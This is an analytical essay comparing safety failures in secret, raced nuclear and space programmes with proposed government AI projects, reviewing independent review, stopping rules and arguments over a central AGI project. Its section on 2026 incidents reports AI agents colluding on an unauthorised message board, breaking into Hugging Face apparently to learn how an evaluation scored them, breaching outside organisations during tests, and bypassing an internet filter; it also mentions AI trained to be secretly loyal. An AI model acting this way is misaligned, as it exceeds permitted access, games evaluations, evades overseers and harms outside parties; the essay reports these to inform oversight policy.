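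DuPont had not predicted xenon poisoning, but its engineers expected a new process to have unforeseen problems and had the authority to insist on preparing for them. The government paid the company's costs plus a fee of one dollar, so DuPont had little financial reason to build a cheaper reactor.

The poisoning threatened the supply of plutonium rather than anyone's life, so even a programme in a hurry had good reason to take this precaution.

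### The Apollo fire

The United States raced the Soviet Union to the Moon in public, with a deadline of the end of the 1960s. On 27 January 1967 a spacecraft fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal for the mission now called Apollo 1.

NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which made ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so nobody could have pulled it open once the fire raised the pressure inside. Because the rocket contained no fuel, NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous. Its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had also used pure oxygen without a fatal fire, which probably gave its engineers false confidence.

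NASA appointed the board of inquiry, and the head of one of its research centres led it, so the inquiry was not independent. But the board published a long and critical report within ten weeks, and committees in both houses of Congress held hearings. Senators learned that an internal NASA review had severely criticised the spacecraft's manufacturer more than a year before the fire.

The board never identified the exact source of the fire, so NASA changed the conditions that had made it deadly. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. Astronauts did not fly again until October 1968. NASA still won the race despite the pause of more than twenty months, landing two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969.

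Openness made the cause of the deaths hard to hide, though it did not prevent the fire. In March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee Soviet cosmonaut, had died after a fire in a test chamber with an oxygen-rich atmosphere. The Soviet Union kept this secret until 1986. News of it might have warned NASA, but American engineers already knew of fires in oxygen chambers in the United States.

### Too few cases

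The K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, was built in secret and in a hurry. In July 1961 one of its reactors lost cooling at sea. The reactor had no backup cooling system, so the crew built one on the spot. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

| | Secret | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Raced | American naval reactors: no reported reactor accident. Hanford: unexpected shutdown, soon overcome. K-19: reactor accident, eight early deaths | Apollo: fire killed three, then a successful landing |
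| No close rival | No clear case | Space shuttle: two accidents, 14 deaths |

Race and secrecy do not by themselves determine a programme's safety record. The American submarines and the K-19 were secret, were part of a race and used broadly similar technology, yet their records are very different. The shuttle programme was open and had no close rival, but more astronauts died in it than in Apollo.

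It is hard to say what has helped these programmes judge risk better. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union and had better factories, so its submarines might have been safer even without Rickover's methods. Separating the effects of secrecy from those of a race would require a secret programme that was not in a race, and there is no clear case of one. Sverdlovsk might qualify if Soviet leaders knew that the Americans had stopped their own programme, but it is not certain that they knew. The cases were also chosen for the table because their results are well known, so they are a poor sample.

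Rickover doubted that anyone could isolate one cause of success, even in his own programme. "Trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work," he told Congress. An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down had once asked him for a single procedure for finding faulty equipment, but the procedure did not solve the admiral's problem. The arrangements below may also depend on other things their users got right.

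### A second team, or a red team

A separate team that repeats an analysis may catch an error because it does not share the first team's habits. For two years the American atomic programme did not realise that a uranium bomb using slow neutrons would fizzle. Ord reports that the British, who had worked on the problem separately, told the Americans about the mistake and how to avoid it.

A second team is of little use if its results go only to the manager of the first. The British warning almost failed to reach the American scientists because Lyman Briggs, who headed the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to them. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

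Two teams can also make the same mistake. The German physicists, for example, seem to have overlooked fast neutrons just as the Americans had. Suppose that each team misses 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of serious errors will get past both. But if the second team misses half of the errors that the first missed, perhaps because both used the same data, 5% will get past both.

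A red team's job is to argue against proceeding. Its members do not need to be brave to object, because their managers have asked them to. Naval Reactors used a milder version of this, in which managers were responsible for encouraging opposing views when nobody disagreed about an issue, according to a comparison of its methods with those of the space programme (NASA, 2003).

The result of an outside review depends heavily on who takes part. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, use the same secret intelligence to challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. Most members already believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and the group concluded that it was. Several of Team B's own estimates later proved much too high. People may also discount an objection when they know someone was assigned to make it.

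### Outside reviewers with clearances

Outsiders can review a secret programme if some of them have permission to see the secrets. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine the Department of Energy's weapons plants and laboratories. Its staff could review Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons and was closed to ordinary inspectors. In January 2000 they concluded that an emergency power system there did not meet the nuclear industry's requirements, according to a list kept by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament.

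The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can also discuss some of its work openly. The transcript of its *Public Meeting* (2003) lists staff from Naval Reactors among those present. But Naval Reactors was exempt from the board's review, and the board can only recommend changes, not order them.

Cleared reviewers can also test whether a programme is using secrecy to hide its mistakes. When GAO questioned the classification of 11 documents at Naval Reactors, the programme's staff agreed that six should not have been classified and that two more were classified too highly. One classified report described a mild electric shock from a vending machine. GAO concluded that the programme was overcautious rather than dishonest, but thought its secrecy had made the public suspicious.

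### Safety staff and stopping rules

A manager who is behind schedule should not be able to relax a safety requirement alone. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme to make sure submarines could keep water out and recover from flooding. The Navy's ship design office, headed by Sullivan (2003), had authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements, while a different office was responsible for acquiring new submarines.

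A NASA team found that Naval Reactors made every engineer responsible for safety instead of having a separate safety office. It also found that critical decisions needed the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager. (A Naval Reactors official helped to check this account.) Yet the team suggested that NASA consider strengthening independent safety analysis.

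These conclusions are compatible. Naval Reactors could build safety into ordinary engineering because its engineers already had the power to delay the work. Where managers are mainly accountable for schedules, separate safety staff are more important, but they need their own money and authority. In February 2003, while the exchange with the Navy was under way, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that NASA's safety staff had depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

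People can also decide in advance what would make them stop, before they are tired and close to success. The simplest such rule works automatically. When the trainee pulled the wrong fuses, the reactor shut down without anyone having to argue about the training schedule.

Most stopping rules can be waived, however, and a rule is much stronger if only somebody outside the project can waive it. In 1985 NASA found serious damage to a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets and imposed a formal constraint on further launches. The official in charge of the boosters then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, without the most senior managers knowing. In January 1986 a seal failed and *Challenger* broke up, killing seven people.

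A rule also works only if there is a warning sign. The shuttle's seals showed damage before they failed completely, but the physicists at Trinity would have had no small fire in the air to warn them to stop. When a danger gives no warning, the programme has to set a standard for the calculation itself, such as who must check it and how large the margin must be.

### Telling a rival

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using the weapon without a code. An American defence official described the idea in a public speech in 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar, since each country was safer if a rogue officer on the other side could not start a war.

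The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons is unusually easy to share, because it does not make a bomb more powerful. Sharing the details is riskier, since they might help someone defeat the locks. Reactor safety is harder to separate from performance. A backup cooling system might have saved the men on the K-19, but American advice on building reliable reactors would also have given the Soviet Union better submarines. According to GAO, the United States had opposed sharing its naval reactor technology since the 1950s, because of its military value and the risk of spreading nuclear technology.

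### Reviewers on the programme's payroll

Often the only people who understand a secret technology work for the programme building it. They may be honest and very able, and they know things outsiders would miss. But the programme grants their clearances, pays them and decides whether to promote them.

It would be a mistake to ignore reviewers who fear for their careers, because their warnings can be as informative as those of independent reviewers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 safety analyses contain a serious flaw. An independent reviewer objects to 40 of the flawed analyses and about 48 of the sound ones. A reviewer who fears for their career objects to only 15 of the flawed analyses and 19 of the sound ones. When either reviewer objects, there is about a 45% chance that the analysis is flawed.

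Approval from a dependent reviewer is much weaker evidence that a programme has no flaw than approval from an independent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a flaw is 5% before any review. The independent reviewer's approval reduces it to 1.1%, but the dependent reviewer's reduces it only to 3.6%. Whenever pressure makes people reluctant to object, their approval should be less informative than their objections. A government should therefore take an internal alarm seriously and be much more cautious about an internal all-clear.

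To be independent inside secrecy, reviewers need several things that a programme's managers would normally control:

- Somebody outside the programme chooses them, and the programme cannot withdraw their clearances.
- Their pay and their next job do not depend on its managers.
- They can see the original data and calculations, and talk to staff in private.
- They can delay a dangerous step, or take an objection directly to somebody who can.
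- They leave a written record that the government will eventually publish.

GAO's review of Naval Reactors met several of these conditions, but its auditors had limited technical expertise and no power to stop a reactor. They could do the work only because Congress knew the programme existed. Congress also protected Rickover, who said it had supported him more consistently than the Navy had. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of members of Congress knew about the bomb, so Congress could hardly have appointed reviewers or protected anyone who objected.

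Expertise is the hardest condition to meet, because a new secret field has few experts and most of them are building the technology. A government can create a second group of experts, as the United States did when it opened the Livermore laboratory in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. Scientists at each laboratory then had a reason to look for the other's mistakes. But both laboratories depended on the government's demand for nuclear weapons, so neither had much reason to argue that a test was too dangerous for anyone to carry out.

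## Would a government AI programme have the same faults?

Livermore and Los Alamos both worked for the government, but private companies build the most capable AI systems. As of late 2026, the United States government has not announced a programme to build its own. American officials often compare AI to the Manhattan Project, and some analysts want the government to take charge of developing it. Whether a government programme would repeat the Manhattan Project's faults depends partly on how much of the project's haste and secrecy it copied.

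### What the American government is doing

In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only make recommendations to Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The proposal was for a state programme whose stated purpose included racing.

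President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The White House order creating it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The work it requires is more limited. The Department of Energy must combine its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and train AI models for particular fields of science. It must also build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to test hypotheses and automate research.

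The Genesis Mission builds AI for scientific research rather than to compete with companies' frontier models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the mission's first year. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing power and access to their models. Both houses of Congress rejected a request to set aside $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The mission's director, Darío Gil, calls it "a decade-long endeavor".

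Unlike the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission is not a secret crash programme. Congress knows about it and debates its budget in public, and its scientists can publish. But the order that created it has a familiar gap. The Secretary of Energy must report each year on six subjects, including the computing platform's capabilities, its scientific results and its partnerships with companies, but not on accidents or near misses. The order discusses risk only in terms of cybersecurity, although it also calls for AI-directed experiments in robotic laboratories and makes biotechnology a priority field. Other laws on laboratory safety still apply, but nobody is required to report accidents in these experiments to the president.

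The government's other recent steps concern AI that companies build. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is also voluntary. Each company promises to control its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results.

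On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its name is misleading, because five days earlier Trump had told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not be an AI research laboratory. A Justice Department task force announced in November coordinates law enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

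| Initiative | What it does |
|---|---|
| Commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | Would build AGI, but is only a recommendation |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Builds AI models and tools for science |
| Review of models before release, June 2026 | Lets officials examine companies' models, if the companies agree |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Commits companies to checks that they arrange themselves |
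| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordinates federal policy |
| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | Coordinates law enforcement |

### The argument for taking charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Others have added to it, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines many of the considerations on each side. Forethought, a research organisation, calls its paper a rough note. The full argument has five premises:

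1. The first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over every other state.
2. A hostile state, most likely China, could be first.
3. Companies cannot protect their models from another state's spies, but a government could.
4. A single project would end the race between American companies and could pool their computing power.
5. The government would use the resulting lead to be careful.

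The security premise is more persuasive for AI than it was for the bomb. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages about the American programme, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model on sufficiently powerful computers. A thief could therefore eliminate most of a lead in a day.

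The fifth premise matters most for safety. If a government would race just as hard with a large lead as with a small one, the other premises show only that a central project might win. Aschenbrenner hoped that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. The two-team race gives this idea some support, since a leader takes more precautions when its rival is further behind.

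### What the critics dispute

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence is dangerous because the country that starts it might lose, the race might cause a war, and the winner might lose control of the AI. They and other critics dispute almost every premise of the case for racing.

Some analysts doubt that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks other states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Other writers they cite think espionage would make any advantage brief. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether the winner could dominate the losers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the "triple risk" paper too, with a third author, so the two papers are not independent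 support for the critics.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the opposite approach in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept that the first state to finish could dominate the others, but argue that this defeats the plan because it gives rivals good reason to stop that state by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, and they want states to rely on this threat to deter each other.

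Together, these arguments create a dilemma for supporters of a race. If the prize is decisive, rivals may fight to prevent anyone from winning it, and if it is not, there is less reason to take risks for it. The nuclear record weakens the first half. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet programme to keep its monopoly. It might have been more tempted if it had known how close the Soviet Union was to having a bomb. Sabotaging a rival's computers is also easier to contemplate than bombing a country that was an ally four years earlier.

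**A close rival.** Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They don't claim it never will be, and a government might reasonably prepare for that. But they point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. American analysts badly overestimated the Soviet missile force even though satellites can photograph missile bases, and an AI project in an ordinary-looking data centre would be harder to assess.

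The Super Intelligence Force may make such mistakes more likely. Clayton leads both the intelligence agencies that have to judge how close China is and the task force that has to keep the United States ahead. He has already said in an interview that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). His conflict of interest is weaker than the Air Force's was during the missile gap, because his task force does not build AI and gains no weapon from a high estimate. He also has better access than most officials to evidence of a false alarm. Still, analysts who report to him may hesitate to tell him that his task force is less urgent than he thinks.

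Forethought thinks it might be harder for a central project to pause for safety, even with a bigger lead, because the government would have justified the project as a way to beat China. The Manhattan Project supports this worry, since it did not slow down after documents found at Strasbourg showed that Germany was not close to a bomb. But its leaders had no reason to think that slowing down would make their work much safer. A government that believed it was about to lose control of its AI would have a stronger motive to stop.

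A state can hope to benefit from a bomb that works as designed, but if nobody can control a superintelligence, every state loses, including the one that built it. In this respect the danger resembles ignition of the atmosphere. Supporters of a central project could reply that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful country should do it first, but this argument works only if the country stays careful while trying to be first.

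These objections don't rule out a government project. Most of them are to racing, and a government could run a single project slowly, with a published safety plan and foreign inspectors. The commission's 2024 proposal is harder to defend because it made the race the purpose of the programme.

### One project or several

Merging the American companies would change how much others raced, even if the government did not intend to race. Forethought separates the effect on competition at home from the effect on competition with China, because a merger could reduce one while increasing the other.

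Merging a country's AI companies into one government project would remove the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because a government could regulate the companies instead of merging them, and because companies sometimes compete to look safer, for example by publishing safety research or finding faults in each other's systems.

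Pooling the companies' computers might give the United States a larger lead over other countries, and so more time to be careful. But a larger organisation might be slower and less inventive. China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to slow the United States down.

The earlier race model shows how these effects could combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of its nearest American rival and 0.3 ahead of its nearest Chinese one. Enmity is 0.4 between the American companies and 1 between the countries. The leader can stay in front only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by enmity. Its American rival limits it to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and its Chinese rival to 0.3/1 = 0.3. The lower limit applies, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.25, or 75%.

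If the government merges the American companies, only the Chinese limit remains, and the risk falls slightly, to 70%. If pooling their computers increases the lead over China to 0.5, the risk falls to 50%. But if China responds with a crash programme that cuts the lead to 0.15, the risk rises to 85%. On these assumptions, merging the companies makes the race safer only if the lead over China stays above 0.25.

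The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more attractive target, and might suffer serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies had. Instead of merging the companies, a government could require each of them to meet a high security standard and help them do so. Forethought thinks a merger would probably make models harder for most thieves to steal, but might not stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive.

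A merger would also leave fewer independent experts to catch mistakes, a problem that earlier secret programmes illustrate. Experts on frontier models now work for several competing companies. They can notice a competitor's mistake, as the British did with the American bomb programme, and they benefit from pointing it out. A single project would employ most of these experts, so the government would have to create independent reviewers to replace the scrutiny that competition now provides.

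Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. The government and the project would depend on each other, the public would have less access to advanced AI, and no other Western developer could match the project. A small group might use it to seize power, perhaps by training its AI to be secretly loyal to them. Such a plan would be harder to detect because there would be fewer outside experts.

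Forethought considers a merger "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, and warns against being very confident that it would be good. Concentrated power is a danger of deliberate use rather than a development risk. Someone who worries only about accidents should therefore give it less weight than Forethought does, which weakens the case against a merger.

### The incidents of 2026

Companies also race and keep secrets, and in 2026 their systems caused harm during testing, so being outside government does not by itself make them a safe alternative.

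In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

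This was development risk in the strict sense, because the harm came from a test and not from a customer misusing the agents or a decision by OpenAI to attack anyone. The harm at Castle Bravo also came from a test, but it was far greater.

OpenAI was also slow to realise what had happened. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

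Anthropic took longer to disclose its own incidents. On 30 July it announced that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The gap of up to about three months does not by itself show concealment, because Anthropic may not have noticed the breaches earlier. But failing to notice is also a serious fault, as it was with the silent neutron counter at Los Alamos.

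Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training models for release and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which resumed on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

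Despite the pauses, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then promised a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, so the trigger is unclear.

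These incidents are evidence that private development can have the same faults as state programmes. The companies were competing, their monitoring failed, and they resumed risky work before finding a lasting fix. Some of the harm fell on people outside the companies who had not agreed to the tests.

Other facts favour the companies. Hugging Face could announce the attack at once because nobody had classified it. METR published its investigation about six weeks later, whereas the full report on the Windscale fire took thirty years to appear. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which never paused, both companies also paused at some disadvantage to themselves while they still had strong competitors.

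A secret government laboratory might have avoided the attack on Hugging Face by keeping its computers disconnected from the internet. But if its AI agents did escape, officials could forbid the victim to discuss what happened. The government might then learn from the failure while other developers repeated it, which was also the danger of the CIA's silence about Mayak.

The comparison has limits. People noticed the known incidents mostly because they affected outsiders, so failures that stayed inside a company may never have become public. No government laboratory has run similar systems in the open. The evidence suggests that publicity helps after an accident, whoever runs the programme, but it is much less clear whether companies are better than governments at preventing one.

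### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) observes that people have compared AI to at least fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In polling she cites, most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's authority. Some members of Congress have tried to limit it. A central AI project might make the problem worse by giving the president control over AI releases as well as nuclear attacks.

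The comparison fails, however, when a company releases a model. A president who launches a missile intends the immediate harm it causes, whereas the harm from a released model depends on what many other people later do with it. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nothing in the history of nuclear weapons resembles giving the public a powerful technology that they can use and improve. Development risk is therefore harder to separate from deliberate use for AI, because a developer may release a model without knowing what its users will be able to do.

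Unlike the atomic bomb, which had one customer, AI has commercial uses, so companies would still hurry to win customers even if the United States and China agreed to slow down. Commercial use also has a benefit, because customers find faults and complain about them. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could report faults in the bomb.

Knowledge of how to build AI is also widespread. A government that took over AI development now would have to recruit people who had already discussed the work with friends and competitors. It could still protect model weights and new discoveries. But everyone knows that powerful AI is possible, so external secrecy would probably gain less time than it did for the bomb, and it would still keep out reviewers.

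AI development doesn't have a single event known in advance to be dangerous, like the Trinity test, either. The physicists at Los Alamos knew which event might ignite the atmosphere and could finish their calculation before it. An AI model might cause harm during training, in an evaluation, while the developer's own staff are using it, or after release. The attack on Hugging Face happened in an evaluation, where developers are supposed to discover dangers before they cause harm, so a single safety review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

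Gradual development can give people warnings that were impossible before the Trinity test. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents could escape from tests and cooperate without permission, and a government could use such failures to decide when to stop. But smaller failures may not always precede the most serious one.

AI has no calculation comparable to LA-602, which relied on an upper limit on how readily nitrogen fuses, and a cautious programme would find this difference the hardest to deal with. No known scientific law limits what a more capable model could do, and Rendall and colleagues describe present methods of measuring capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Tests based on these methods therefore provide weaker reassurance than LA-602 did.

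The nuclear comparison is therefore poor for the technology but better for how people behave. A mistaken belief that a rival exists, reluctance to stop and reviewers who depend on the programme are not specific to nuclear technology. They could affect an AI programme in the same way, whether a government or a company ran it.

### Safeguards for a central project

Forethought suggests several ways to make a single project less dangerous. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could require the project to disclose its models' capabilities and its own analyses of their risks. It could also restrict the project's links with the rest of the government and forbid it to invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

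These proposals address concentrated power better than accidents. Publishing risk analyses would help with both, because outsiders could check the reasoning. Details that would help someone build a weapon would have to stay secret, so the project would also need outside reviewers with clearances, like those who examined Naval Reactors.

The White House Accord could be a starting point for such reviews, but a weak one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The companies can therefore choose their auditors and much of what the auditors check. The accord also gives auditors no stated power to delay a test. Its signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).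 If a government copied the accord's arrangement for its own project, the people who wanted to proceed would still choose their reviewers.

The table matches safeguards to the faults of earlier programmes. The safeguards on power and published risk analyses come from Forethought, and the others are based on lessons from the nuclear and space programmes.

| Fault | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
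|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe a false alarm about a rival | Analysts who do not answer to the project estimate the rival's progress and regularly revise their estimate | A rival can hide its work or bluff |
| The project keeps hurrying after its reason has gone | Congress must renew the project when the evidence about the rival changes | Members may fear looking weak |
| Nobody outside checks the danger | The project publishes its risk analyses, and cleared reviewers see the rest | Few experts are independent |
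| Staff do not know about hazards in other teams' work | Safety information crosses internal barriers by default | More people can leak it |
| Managers waive a rule to meet a deadline | Only someone outside the project can permit a waiver | That person may face the same political pressure |
| A few people gain too much power | Several companies sell access, and the law limits what the project may do | The project may become powerful enough to ignore the law |

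Forethought worries most about the last weakness. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a competitor, but a government project would keep its market arrangements only as long as officials chose to. Checks set up before the project has powerful AI might not survive once it does.

Requiring the project to report incidents would be simpler. The Super Intelligence Force is expected to examine how people report breaches and other AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A useful rule would require both government laboratories and companies to report even failures that nobody outside had noticed. Otherwise, reviewers would see only the accidents the public already knew about, and the record would be as incomplete as it is for nuclear and biological programmes.

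A more ambitious alternative is to avoid a central project. *AI 2040*, from AI Futures, a group of forecasters and researchers, describes a world in which all AI research is public, dozens of companies are allowed to catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Each state could destroy the others' AI computers, which helps deter cheating. This arrangement would remove much of the secrecy and spread expertise widely enough for independent review.

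It would also put far more developers close to the frontier, which makes a race more dangerous if the agreement fails. Its success depends on whether states can detect hidden projects, which American intelligence agencies found so difficult with Soviet missiles. Computers for advanced AI need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, which should make a big secret project easier to find, but inspectors might still miss a smaller one.

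Congress has more power over any future American project than it had over the Manhattan Project. It has already refused some of the money for the Genesis Mission, and it could make outside review and incident reports a condition of the rest. That would be easier while the mission still needs money and the companies still employ most of the experts who could advise on it.
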